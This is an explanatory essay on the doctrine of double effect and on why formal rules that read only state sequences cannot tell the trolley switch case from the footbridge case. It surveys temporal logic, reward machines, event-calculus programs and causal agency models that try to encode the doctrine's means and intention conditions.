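# Behaviors with identical state sequences that the doctrine of double effect judges differently

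## What the doctrine of double effect says and what a state sequence records

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about actions with both good and bad results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. Philosophers and theologians apply the doctrine to bombing in war, pain relief for dying patients, abortion and self-defense.

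The best-known illustration is a pair of cases. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. In one case, a bystander can turn a switch and send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a man in front of it. Either action kills one person and saves five. Many people think it permissible to turn the switch and wrong to push the man. According to the doctrine, the cases differ because the death on the side track does nothing to save the five, whereas on the footbridge the trolley stops only because it hits the man.

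The two cases can produce the same state sequence, where each state records whether the trolley is moving and who is still alive. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give the doctrine to a machine as a formal rule, because many such rules take only a state sequence as input.

### The four conditions

Thomas Aquinas is usually credited with the doctrine. Augustine had held that killing in self-defense was impermissible. Aquinas argued in the *Summa Theologica* that one act can have two effects of which the agent intends only one, so a defender can intend to save his own life without intending the attacker's death, even though his act causes both. He added that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, because the act is out of proportion to its end.

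Later Catholic writers made a checklist of this. Joseph Mangan's version, from 1949, allows an action with a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions at once:

1. The action in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

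Pushing the man off the footbridge meets two of these conditions. Saving five lives is proportionate to the loss of one, and Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) point out in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* that pushing is not wrong in itself in the way that stealing or lying is. The doctrine condemns the push because it fails the conditions about intention and means.

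The doctrine owes its place in modern secular ethics largely to Philippa Foot. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) borrowed two terms from Jeremy Bentham. A person *directly* intends her ends and the means she takes to them, and *obliquely* intends the consequences she foresees that are neither. In these terms, the doctrine is that one may sometimes bring about by oblique intention what one may not directly intend. Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram, who steers toward one man to avoid five, with a judge who has an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages. She rejected the doctrine as the explanation of the difference between the two cases, arguing that it is enough that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. Whether the doctrine is true is a separate question from whether a formal rule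 can express it.

Foot also corrected a common misreading of the doctrine, that it permits any harm the agent foresees but does not intend. In her example, merchants sell cooking oil they know is poisonous, and gravediggers short of work give away the same oil to create demand for graves. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but both groups are murderers, because earning a living does not justify killing people, whether their deaths are intended or only foreseen. Some secular versions of the doctrine allow harm as a means but require a stronger justification for it than for harm as a side effect. Under these versions, the verdicts still differ when the benefit is large enough to justify the harm as a side effect but not as a means.

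### States, vocabularies and formulas

To check a system's behavior, computer scientists first choose a vocabulary, which is a finite list of statements that can be true or false, such as "the trolley is moving". A state is the set of listed statements that are true at one moment. A state sequence, or trace, gives the states in order from the start of the behavior to its end. It leaves out anything the vocabulary does not cover, however important.

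Take five facts for the trolley: it is moving (*moving*), the agent has acted (*acted*), the trolley has struck someone (*struck*), the one person is alive (*one*), and the five are alive (*five*). Suppose the agent turns the switch, and the trolley runs down the side track, kills the person there and comes to rest. The record looks like this:

| Step | moving | acted | struck | one | five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
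| 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Temporal logic is a formal language for making claims about such a sequence, which is also called a trace. Its best-known version, linear temporal logic, comes from Amir Pnueli's work on program verification. *Tempus fugit* (2026), a paper about a game that uses the logic, notes that traces may be finite or infinite. Formulas join facts with "and", "or" and "not", and add a few operators for time: G ("at every step from here on"), F ("at some step from here on"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) defines U exactly. The formula φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j no earlier than i, and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including,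 j.

"G five" is true of the record above because the five are alive at all four steps. "One U struck" is also true, because the one person is alive at steps 0 and 1, and at step 2 the trolley has struck someone. "G moving" is false because the trolley is not moving at step 3. A formula is true of a whole sequence if it holds at the first step, so every formula divides all possible sequences into those that satisfy it and those that do not.

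Many norms can be checked using only a record of what happened and in what order. *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016) shows this for a set of privacy rules that an earlier critic had used as evidence against expressing norms in such a logic. The rules forbid collecting personal information without a court's authorization, but excuse the offense if the data is destroyed before anyone looks at it. They also forbid collecting medical information. Three short formulas sort every possible run into fully compliant, weakly compliant or violating. The proportion condition of double effect can also be checked from such a record, at least where proportion is a matter of counting deaths.

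### Why no formula over the five facts can express the doctrine

In the footbridge case, the agent pushes the man at step 1, the trolley hits him at step 2, and his body stops it by step 3. If the distances are set so that the timing matches, every entry in the table is the same as in the switch case. The switch and the footbridge are therefore a matched pair in this vocabulary, two behaviors with the same state sequence but different verdicts under the doctrine.

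Turning the switch and pushing the man produce the same state sequence, w. Suppose a formula φ expressed the doctrine, so that φ was true of the state sequence of every permissible behavior and false of the state sequence of every impermissible one. Because turning the switch is permissible and pushing the man is impermissible, φ would be both true and false of w. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

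The proof doesn't depend on which operators the formula uses, so a longer formula, a richer logic, and any program whose only input is w all fail for the same reason. The designer of such a rule can only choose between two mistakes: rejecting w, which forbids turning the switch, or accepting w, which permits the push.

The limit also applies to rules that a machine learns. Roy and Huang's system finds a formula by asking a person to label traces as acceptable or not, and it keeps only the candidates that agree with every label so far. If the person labels w acceptable with the switch in mind, and later labels it unacceptable with the footbridge in mind, no formula of any size agrees with both labels, and the learner has no candidates left. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) proposed inferring temporal formulas from observed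 behavior, partly because critics had said that learned reward functions, especially as a way to teach ethics, were hard to explain and unable to represent complex goals that extend over time. Temporal formulas address both criticisms, but they cannot judge the two behaviors in a matched pair differently.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, has the same problem when the reward depends on the trace alone. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses reward machines, which read a trace one state at a time and give rewards as they move between their own internal states. In one example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, and 0 otherwise, so the reward machine has to keep track of whether the agent went to the coffee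 machine first. Each trace determines a single path through the reward machine, so two behaviors with the same trace earn the same reward at every step. The paper explicitly makes the necessary assumption that the labels preserve enough information for the trace to determine the reward. That assumption is false when the labels record only these five facts and the reward is supposed to follow the doctrine.

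A formula that accepts w still gives the right answer in a world that has a switch and no footbridge. The problem arises only when the same formula must also cover a world with a footbridge. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a similar result about instructions concerning what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks the agent's possible strategies just as the instruction does, but no single reward function does so in every environment unless the instruction's reference to possibility makes no difference. The parallel is loose, since the doctrine also depends on intentions, which a description of the environment leaves out.

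### Three sources of matched pairs

How much the argument proves depends on why two behaviors share a trace. The switch and the footbridge share one only because the five facts are so coarse. If we add a sixth fact, "the agent has pushed someone", the traces differ at step 1, and the formula "G not pushed" is true of the switch and false of the footbridge. Recording which track the trolley is on would also separate them. The pair therefore shows that the five facts leave out too much, but not that temporal logic cannot express the doctrine.

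Still, a rule against pushing differs from the doctrine. It would forbid shoving a man out of the trolley's path to save his life and permit dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor. It matches the doctrine on this pair of cases only because the harmful means happens to involve pushing.

Other pairs contain the same events but differ in which events cause which. Suppose an agent presses a button. A technician dies of an electric shock and slumps over a lever, and a moment later the trolley loses power and stops short of the five. In one setup, the button cuts the power directly, the shock is an unwanted side effect, and the lever does nothing. In the other, the button delivers only the shock, and the technician's weight on the lever cuts the power. An agent who knows the wiring uses the technician as a means only in the second setup, though the same events occur in the same order in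 both. A state sequence records that order but not the causal relations on which the means condition depends. In the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the condition, the good effect must flow from the action at least as immediately as the bad one "in the order of causality, though not necessarily in the order of time".

Claims about causes are often claims about what would have happened otherwise, and a single trace is not enough to check them. To express such claims, Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, had to add new operators to temporal logic, along with a universe of other possible traces and a measure of which are closest to the actual one. In their example, an elevator shuttles forever between the bottom and middle floors of a three-floor building. If it had gone up twice in a row, it would have reached the top, but in a building where the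 motor jams at the middle floor, it would not have. The actual shuttling is the same in both buildings. One could record "the motor jams" or "the lever is live" as a further fact. That separates the traces, but the formula then has to encode what a live lever does, and the next case will have some other mechanism.

In the hardest pairs, the causes are also the same, and only the agent's intention differs. Foot mentions getting a man to go to sea in a leaky boat, where the person responsible may intend his death or merely foresee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one doctor who injects a large dose of morphine to hasten a patient's death, and another who gives the same dose to relieve pain, foreseeing that the patient will die sooner. The entry adds that the belief that such drugs tend to hasten death is mistaken, so the example has to stipulate that they do. The two cases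 then have the same drug, dose and death, with the same causal links between them.

An agent's intention affects its behavior, but many of the effects would appear only if events went differently. Foot observes that if the man on the track finds a foothold and survives, the tram driver does not get off and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs his victim dead, so if the hanging fails he must find another way to kill him. When everything goes as expected, the trace does not show this difference. A record that included the agent's plans could distinguish even these pairs, and such a record is at least conceivable for a program whose plans can be inspected.

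### Adding "the harm was a means" as a fact

One objection is that we could add the missing fact, "the harm was a means", to the vocabulary. The formula would then be easy to write, since it would only require that this fact is never true and that the good outweighs the harm. As a point about logic the objection is correct, because the traces in a matched pair would now differ on that fact and the proof above would no longer apply.

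But someone or something still has to decide in each case when the new fact is true, and that decision is the moral reasoning. Berreby and colleagues criticize an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya on these grounds. In that program, the rule for the switch ends in a term for unintentional killing, the rule for the push ends in a term for intentional killing, and a further constraint rules out intentional killings. The push rule's conditions are that a human stops the train and dies. These conditions don't settle whether the killing is intentional, so the programmer supplied the answer and could as easily have written the other term. Each new variation on the trolley problem also needs its own program.

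Asking people to label whether a harm was intended creates a different problem. Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, one bystander might divert a trolley onto a workman to save five people, and another might do so to spare a rare wildflower. The workman's death plays the same causal role in both cases, so someone who says that only the second bystander intended it has probably based the label on their moral judgment of the act. A formula that uses this label to evaluate the act just reproduces that judgment.

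The added fact is useful if a general procedure can compute it from a description of the case that does not already contain the moral answer. The standard event calculus, a logic of how events make facts true or false over time, lacks such a procedure. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) notes that the calculus cannot express that one effect is a means to another, and adds an operator to do so. Berreby and colleagues use only events and facts, and try to derive whether one effect is a means to another from chains of causing and preventing.

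## The switch and the footbridge in the event calculus

Berreby and colleagues put both trolley cases into a single description. To keep a train from reaching five workmen, the agent can throw a switch, sending the train toward one person walking on the side track, or push an onlooker off a bridge to stop it. The description lists each event's preconditions and effects, and general rules derive the rest. It does not mention means, side effects or intentions.

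### Events, fluents, preconditions and effects

In the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, a *fluent* is a fact that can change over time, such as "the onlooker is alive" or "the train is on section 2 of the main track". An *event* happens at a particular moment. Its *preconditions* are the fluents that must hold for it to happen, and its *effects* are the fluents it makes true or false from the next moment on. Most fluents keep their value until an event changes it. The train's position is an exception in this model because the train spends only one moment on each section.

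At the start, the train is on section 0 of the main track, the workmen are on section 4, the walker is on section 3 of the side track and the onlooker is on the bridge. Four kinds of event can follow:

| Event | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The train is on main section 0 | The train is on side section 0 instead |
| Push | The onlooker is on the bridge | The onlooker is on main section 2 |
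| Run | The train is on some section | The train is on the next section |
| Crash | The train and some people are on the same section | The people are dead and the train goes no further |

Switching and pushing are actions, so they happen only if the agent performs them. Running and crashing are automatic and happen as soon as their preconditions hold. When running and crashing are both possible, crashing takes priority, so a train that reaches people hits them instead of rolling on.

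Neither action has a death as a direct effect. The switch moves the train, the push moves the onlooker, and the crashes that follow cause the deaths. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) point out in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* that some programs instead list the death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it resemble shooting someone. Under the rules of Berreby and colleagues, an action that directly takes away someone's life and secures no one's rights is wrong in itself, so listing the death this way would be enough to forbid the switch.

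Other programs compare the state before the action with the state at the end and attribute every change to the agent. Sarmiento and colleagues object that if a hitman shoots one of the people before the train changes track, this method attributes the death to the person at the switch. The remedy in both cases is to model how the train moves and have the program use that model to trace the deaths back to their causes.

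### From the push to the crash that never happens

The program of Berreby and colleagues produces these two runs:

| Time | If the agent switches | If the agent pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The switch sends the train to side section 0 | The onlooker lands on main section 2, and the train runs to main section 1 |
| 1 | The train runs to side section 1 | The train runs to main section 2 |
| 2 | The train runs to side section 2 | The train crashes into the onlooker |
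| 3 | The train runs to side section 3 | |
| 4 | The train crashes into the walker | |

The deaths come at different times, so these runs are not yet a matched pair. If the walker were on side section 1, both crashes would happen at time 2, and a record of only the five facts used in the previous section would be the same for both runs. The program would still give the two actions different verdicts, because its rules for means depend on the links between events, not on when the crashes happen.

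The first kind of link is *consequence*. A fluent is a consequence of an event if the event happens, the fluent is one of its effects, and the fluent holds at the next moment. An event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent is one of the event's preconditions, the fluent holds, and the event happens. Consequences chain together. The push puts the onlooker on main section 2, his presence there is a precondition of the crash, and the crash happens, so the crash is a consequence of the push.

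These rules determine causes from what actually happened. Berreby and colleagues chose them over a simpler test, under which an event is a cause only if the result would not have occurred without it. In their example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands by with a rock he would have thrown if she had not. The bottle would have shattered either way, so by the simpler test Suzy's throw did not cause it to shatter. Following the actual chain of events from her throw to the broken bottle correctly identifies the throw as the cause.

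*Prevention* needs a different rule, because the prevented event never happens. One event prevents another if three things are true:

1. The first event ends a fluent that the second event depends on, either directly or through a series of other events.
2. The second event's other preconditions hold.
3. The second event does not happen.

To check the first requirement, the program follows links that the lists of preconditions and effects allow, even if the events in them never happened. The crash with the onlooker ends the fluent "the train is on main section 2". From that section, the train could have continued to section 3 and then to section 4, where the workmen are. The train never hits the workmen, so the crash with the onlooker prevents a crash with them.

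If the agent throws the switch instead, that action prevents the crash with the workmen, because it takes the train off main section 0, where the same route begins. The crash with the walker prevents nothing, because it stops the train on side section 3, and no route leads from there to the workmen.

### The rule that forbids the push

An event is undesirable if it takes away a right, in this case the right to stay alive. Both possible crashes on the main track and the crash on the side track are therefore undesirable. The rule that decides the footbridge case makes an action impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. The push is impermissible under this rule because it leads to the crash with the onlooker, which prevents the crash with the workmen. The rule does not apply to the switch, because the only undesirable event the switch leads to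 is the crash with the walker, and that crash does not prevent another undesirable event.

The switch also meets the other conditions, since it is not wrong in itself and it kills one person but saves five. If the numbers on the two tracks are swapped, the program classifies the switch as impermissible because the harm is disproportionate. The published program must select exactly one of the two actions, with no option to do nothing, and it selects the switch.

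Berreby and colleagues merge two of the doctrine's conditions into this rule, arguing that using an event as a means amounts to intending it and that an unintended side effect cannot be a means. The two conditions need separate tests only if a program models intentions explicitly. The single rule works for an agent who only wants to save the workmen. But if the agent hates the walker and throws the switch to kill him, his death is the agent's end, and the doctrine condemns the act. The program still permits it, because the chain of events is the same and the program does not represent what the agent wants.

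Three companion rules cover the other combinations of causing and preventing good and bad events. Two of them can never apply as printed, because they require the action to prevent a good event that itself causes or prevents something else. Under the definitions, a prevented event never happens, but an event must happen to cause or prevent anything. The program therefore cannot recognize a means that consists of blocking something good, such as turning back one patient's ambulance so that its crew can treat five others. The trolley cases do not need these two rules.

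### Intentional killing as a label

The program that Berreby and colleagues criticize is from Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. It covers six trolley cases, and its verdicts match those of most people in earlier studies. In the footbridge case, the agent may have both a man and a rock within reach. The program labels a killing intentional only if a human stops the train, so it rules out pushing the man and selects shoving the rock.

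This is more than a list of verdicts, since the program distinguishes the man from the rock and applies the same ban on intentional killing in all six cases. But as the previous section explained, the programmer has already decided which killings are intentional. Berreby and colleagues add that the programmer also states the link between the action and its outcome, so the program cannot use causal reasoning to judge responsibility. In their own program, the trolley-specific part contains only positions, preconditions, effects, numbers of people and a list of rights, so a programmer could move the workmen or add a track without deciding again whether a killing is intentional.

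### Intention and means as separate conditions

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* also starts from the event calculus, but adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. One of these, **I**(a, t, φ), means that at time t, agent a intends φ to be true.

The paper argues that ordinary logic handles such attitudes badly, and gives an example about knowledge. Someone knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe is the owner of the knife. Ordinary logic lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", so it follows that the person does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. The paper makes this objection to both earlier systems. The objection does not affect the trolley verdicts of Berreby and colleagues, whose program represents no one's attitudes, but it would matter if they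 added intentions, as they hope to.

The formal conditions apply to a theory Γ, a set of formulas containing what the agent knows about the world. A function μ gives each fluent a utility at each moment, and the check runs up to a chosen time H, the horizon. An action at time t satisfies the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- **F1:** The action is not forbidden in itself.
- **F2:** The action's net utility is greater than a positive threshold γ.
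- **F3a:** The agent intends at least one good effect.
- **F3b:** The agent intends no bad effect.
- **F4:** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

For F2, the net utility is the total utility of the fluents the action starts minus that of the fluents it ends, summed over every moment from t + 1 to H.

A fifth condition, F5, requires that the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action. The paper leaves F5 out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) later restated F5 to require that the agent want the situation to be different and believe that it would not perform the action in a different situation.

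### Removing the man from the theory

F4 needs a definition of a means. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* defines a harm as a means to a later good result by deleting from the theory every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm. The harm was a means if the remaining formulas imply that the good result fails, and a side effect if the good result still occurs.

The first step is to list the entities that a fluent mentions. In the conference version's examples, "Jack is hungry" mentions only Jack, while "Jack is married to Mary's sister" mentions Jack, Mary's sister and Mary. In the paper's notation, ⊙(f) is the set of entities in a fluent f, and ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) is what remains of Γ after deleting every formula that mentions any of them.

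The central formula of the definition contains a slip. It tests whether the good result g fails at time t₂ given this set of formulas:

Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f))

The minus sign takes away the formulas that the test should keep, and leaves only those that mention the entities in f. The paper's own explanation describes the opposite, removing the formulas that mention those entities. The intended test is therefore this one, where ⊢ means "implies":

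⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

Suppose someone throws a stone and breaks a window. Without the stone, the window does not break, so the throw counts as a means to breaking it. According to the paper, the definition is imperfect and becomes less intuitive when the two events share an object. If someone hits a window with a bat, for instance, the test removes the window as well as the bat.

In the trolley cases, the harm is the death of the one person, so the test deletes every formula that mentions him. In the switch case, the remaining formulas still describe a trolley that turns onto the other track, and the people on the first track survive. In the footbridge case, no one is left to push, so the trolley continues along the track and kills the people on it. The death is therefore a side effect in the switch case and a means in the footbridge case.

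The result also depends on how the theory is written. The test deletes whole formulas, so if a single formula gave the starting positions of everyone on the tracks, removing one person would also delete the positions of the others. Whoever writes the theory must therefore put such facts in separate formulas.

### The simulation

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* tests the conditions on smaller versions of the two cases, with two people to save instead of five. The two people are at positions 4 and 5 on the first track. In the first scenario, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 onto a second track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person onto position 3 of the first track, where the trolley will hit him and stop.

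Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. Taken literally, F2 would reject both actions. The only death either action causes is the third person's, and the two survivors add nothing to the total because their deaths never begin. The benefit appears only when the action is compared with doing nothing, and the paper did simulate each scenario with and without the action. With the action, one person dies instead of two, so the gain is 1 at each moment after the other deaths would have occurred, which is above the threshold. An action that killed one person to save one other would gain 0 and fail.

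The simulation produced these figures:

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the theory | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Result for F4 | Holds | Fails |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for the two scenarios together. Both actions passed all three. The scenarios differed only in F4, which the push failed because the third person's death was a means to saving the other two.

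The push passes F3b, which forbids intending a bad effect, because of how the simulation assigns intentions. The theory contains an obligation to keep the first two people alive, the agent believes it has this obligation, and a rule of the logic turns the believed obligation into an intention. No formula gives the agent an intention to kill the third person, and no rule derives an intention to use a means from an intention to reach an end.

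Under this model, the agent can push a man in front of a trolley to stop it without intending his death, whereas Berreby and colleagues would count the crash as intended because it is a means. The two approaches reach the same verdict because the push fails F4 anyway. But F3b did not help distinguish the cases, so the simulation is evidence about the test for a means, not about detecting bad intentions. Keeping the conditions separate is still useful, since an agent that throws the switch because it wants the walker dead would fail F3b, provided that its theory included that intention. Checking this in a real machine would require access to what the machine intends. The separation also leaves room for the doctrine of triple effect, a more permissive principle that allows some harms as means if the agent does not intend them.

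### Where the two tests disagree

Berreby and colleagues trace the events that actually led to the good result, while *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* removes the victim and checks whether the good result would still occur. Both approaches use more than a state sequence. The first needs the preconditions and effects of events, and the second needs a theory that predicts what happens when part of it is missing. They give the same answers for the switch and the footbridge but can differ on other cases.

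In one such case, the technician from the previous section dies of a shock when the agent presses a button. The button cuts the trolley's power directly in the first setup, but in the second his body cuts it by falling on a lever. Without the technician, the trolley would still stop in the first setup but not in the second, so his death is a means only in the second.

The rules of Berreby and colleagues permit both if the shock and the movement of the lever are separate events. In the second setup, the shock kills the technician but does not itself cut the power, so it does not meet the definition of preventing the crash. The movement of the lever prevents the crash but harms no one. The rule applies only when a single event is both harmful and preventive, and no event in this setup is both. It applies to the footbridge because the same crash kills the onlooker and stops the train.

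A further rule could easily close this gap. It would forbid an action that leads to a harmful event if that event causes a second one that prevents some other harm. This would forbid the technician's action but still permit the switch, since the walker's death leads to nothing that protects the workmen.

The entity-removal test works poorly when something else would have served the same purpose as the victim. In one of the six cases in Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier program, a switch makes a footbridge collapse in front of the trolley. The wreckage stops the trolley, and a man standing on the bridge dies. Most people consider this permissible.

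In a variant of the case, the man falls a little closer to the trolley than the wreckage does, so the trolley hits him first and his body stops it. If we remove the man from the theory, the wreckage stops the trolley instead, so his death counts as a side effect. If we follow the actual events, the collision with the man kept the trolley from reaching the five, so it counts as a means. The backup wreckage doesn't affect the second answer, just as Billy's rock doesn't affect whether Suzy broke the bottle.

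Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, replaced their hand-written labels with a test that has the same difficulty. It asks whether the agent's goal would have failed if the harm had not occurred. The program answers this in three steps, adapted from Judea Pearl's work on causation:

1. It finds assumptions that explain what happened, such as that the agent pushed the man.
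2. It makes the harm false by force, overriding the rule that would normally produce it, and leaves the other rules in place.
3. It checks whether the goal is still achieved.

On the footbridge, if the trolley does not hit the man, it does not stop and the five die, so hitting him is a means. With the switch, the five survive even if the trolley does not hit the person on the side track. This test changes one fact and leaves the man in the scenario, so it does not depend on which formulas mention him. But in the altered bridge case, the wreckage would still save the five, so the collision with the man again counts as a side effect.

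Sarmiento and colleagues deal with backups by using a different definition of a cause, from the legal scholar Richard Wright. He defines a cause as a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. In one of their examples, two factories discharge waste into a lake at the same time, and either discharge alone would be enough to leave a village without drinking water. Both discharges are causes under Wright's definition, but neither is under a test based on what would have happened otherwise, because the village would still have lost its water if only one had been absent. However, Sarmiento and colleagues leave prevention for future work, and the verdict on the footbridge depends on one crash preventing another.

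*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* uses yet another definition of means in its version of the doctrine for STRIPS-style planners, where each action has preconditions and adds or deletes facts. One effect is a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action adds the second. A plan that consists only of pushing the man has no later action, so it contains no means by this definition. In longer plans, a harm can count as a means when it isn't one. If an early action requires a harm, the harm counts as a means to every benefit that any later action adds, even if the two are unrelated.

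In the altered bridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, though the wreckage would have been enough. Under the doctrine, whether the agent used him as a means depends on the agent's plan. Someone who was relying on his body did, but someone who expected the wreckage to stop the trolley did not. The events and their causes are the same for both people, so following the causal chain gives the same answer for both, and so does removing the man.

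## A care robot's lie and an overloaded boat in causal agency models

A causal agency model describes a moral choice with true-or-false facts and equations that determine some of those facts from others. A harm is a means if forcing it to be false makes a benefit disappear, a test similar to the one in Pereira and Saptawijaya's later program. The model also lists the agent's intentions and assigns a number to each result, so every condition of double effect can be written as a formula about one model.

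The approach goes back to Martin Mose Bentzen, whose paper *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016) combined a logic of agency with Judea Pearl's causal networks. Actions are the roots of the network, and an agent's intentions are sets of consequences. In *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), he reduced the question of whether an action is permissible to that of whether a certain formula is true. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) turned this into a software library for robots, and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) applies the same kind of model to a smart home.

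### Actions, equations and intentions

The model of Lindner and colleagues has six parts:

- A, the actions, which include refraining
- C, the consequences
- F, the structural equations, one for each consequence
- I, the intentions, one set of facts for each action
- u, the utilities, which are whole numbers attached to facts
- W, the options, each of which makes exactly one action true

The equation c := a ∧ ¬b means that c is true when a is true and b is false. No fact may depend on itself, even indirectly, so the equations determine every consequence once the agent chooses an action. An intention set must contain the action and can't contain both a fact and its opposite. The action must also influence every consequence in the set.

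An *intervention* sets a fact's value directly, ignoring that fact's equation. As worded in Lindner and colleagues, it leaves all other facts unchanged. This can't be right, because then no fact could cause another. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the rule the examples need, which is to recalculate the facts outside the intervention from their equations. In that paper's example, pressing a switch turns on a lamp, and the lamp lets the agent read. If we force the lamp off while the agent presses the switch, the reading stops too.

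A fact y is a *but-for cause* of φ if both are true and forcing y to be false makes φ false. For an option w in a model M, the definition is:

M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M<sub>¬y</sub>, w ⊨ ¬φ

Here ⊨ means "makes true", and M<sub>¬y</sub> is the model after the intervention. A *direct consequence* of an action is anything the action is a but-for cause of, however many steps separate them. The printed definition covers only facts that are true, but the published verdicts make sense only if negated facts, such as "the five do not die", also count.

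### The five conditions

Lindner and colleagues count an action as permissible under double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. The action's own utility is at least 0.
2. No intended consequence has negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has positive utility.
4. No direct consequence with negative utility is a but-for cause of a consequence with positive utility.
5. The utilities of the direct consequences add up to more than 0.

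Conditions 2 and 3 split Mangan's requirement that the agent intend the good effect and not the bad one. Condition 5 is a rather limited version of proportionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Catholic tradition also considers how certain the harm is and how much it depends on the act.

In the published trolley model, throwing the switch causes one death, with a utility of −1, and prevents five, with a utility of +5, for a total of 4. Setting the one death to false still leaves the five alive, so condition 4 holds too, and throwing the switch is permissible.

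The verdict on the bystander depends on the +5 for survival. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, use the same numbers but note that survival could be given a utility of 0, since the five are already alive. They say their findings don't depend on this choice, but they don't apply double effect. With 0 for survival, the bystander would intend nothing of positive utility and the total would be −1, so conditions 3 and 5 would forbid the switch.

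Condition 4 also forbids more than the doctrine does, because it applies to any benefit of the harm, even one the agent didn't seek. Suppose the person on the side track has a niece who will inherit his house. His death causes something good, so condition 4 forbids turning the switch, even though the bystander doesn't care about the inheritance. Lindner and Bentzen's definition of using someone as a means avoids this problem because it requires that something affecting the person be a cause of one of the agent's *goals*. They check the definition on the switch case, where the agent would still reach every goal if the one person somehow survived.

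### Three facts, two models

Two models that don't come from these papers isolate condition 4 with only three facts: the action *a*, one person's death *d* and the rescue of five others *s*. The utilities are u(a) = 0, u(d) = −1 and u(s) = 5, and the agent intends *a* and *s*.

| | Side-effect model | Means model |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | d := a, s := a | d := a, s := d |
| The agent acts | d true, s true | d true, s true |
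| The agent refrains | d false, s false | d false, s false |
| The agent acts, and we force d to be false | s true | s false |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

Both models meet conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, with a total utility of 4. Only the means model fails condition 4, because its rescue depends on the death, while the rescue in the side-effect model would happen without it.

The technician example fits this pair. The equation for the rescue is s := a if the button cuts the trolley's power directly, and s := d if the technician's body cuts it by falling on the lever. The two models give the same state sequence when the agent presses the button, as before, and also when the agent does not. A rule that uses only these sequences therefore cannot distinguish the models, even if it compares both options. One such rule is the HERA library's utilitarian principle, which permits whichever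 option has the highest total utility and so permits the action in both models.

How much do the two traces leave open? If d := a, then they settle only that *s* is true when *a* and *d* are both true, and false when both are false. Four equations fit:

| Equation for s | s when the agent acts and we force d to be false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| s := a | True | Permissible |
| s := a ∨ d | True | Permissible |
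| s := d | False | Impermissible |
| s := a ∧ d | False | Impermissible |

So a complete record of what each option leads to is consistent with two models under which the doctrine permits the action and two under which it forbids it. The equation s := a ∨ d describes a rescue with a backup, like the footbridge whose wreckage would have stopped the trolley if the man's body had not. The but-for test treats the death in this case as a side effect, so it has the same drawback as the other tests that remove the harm and check what still happens.

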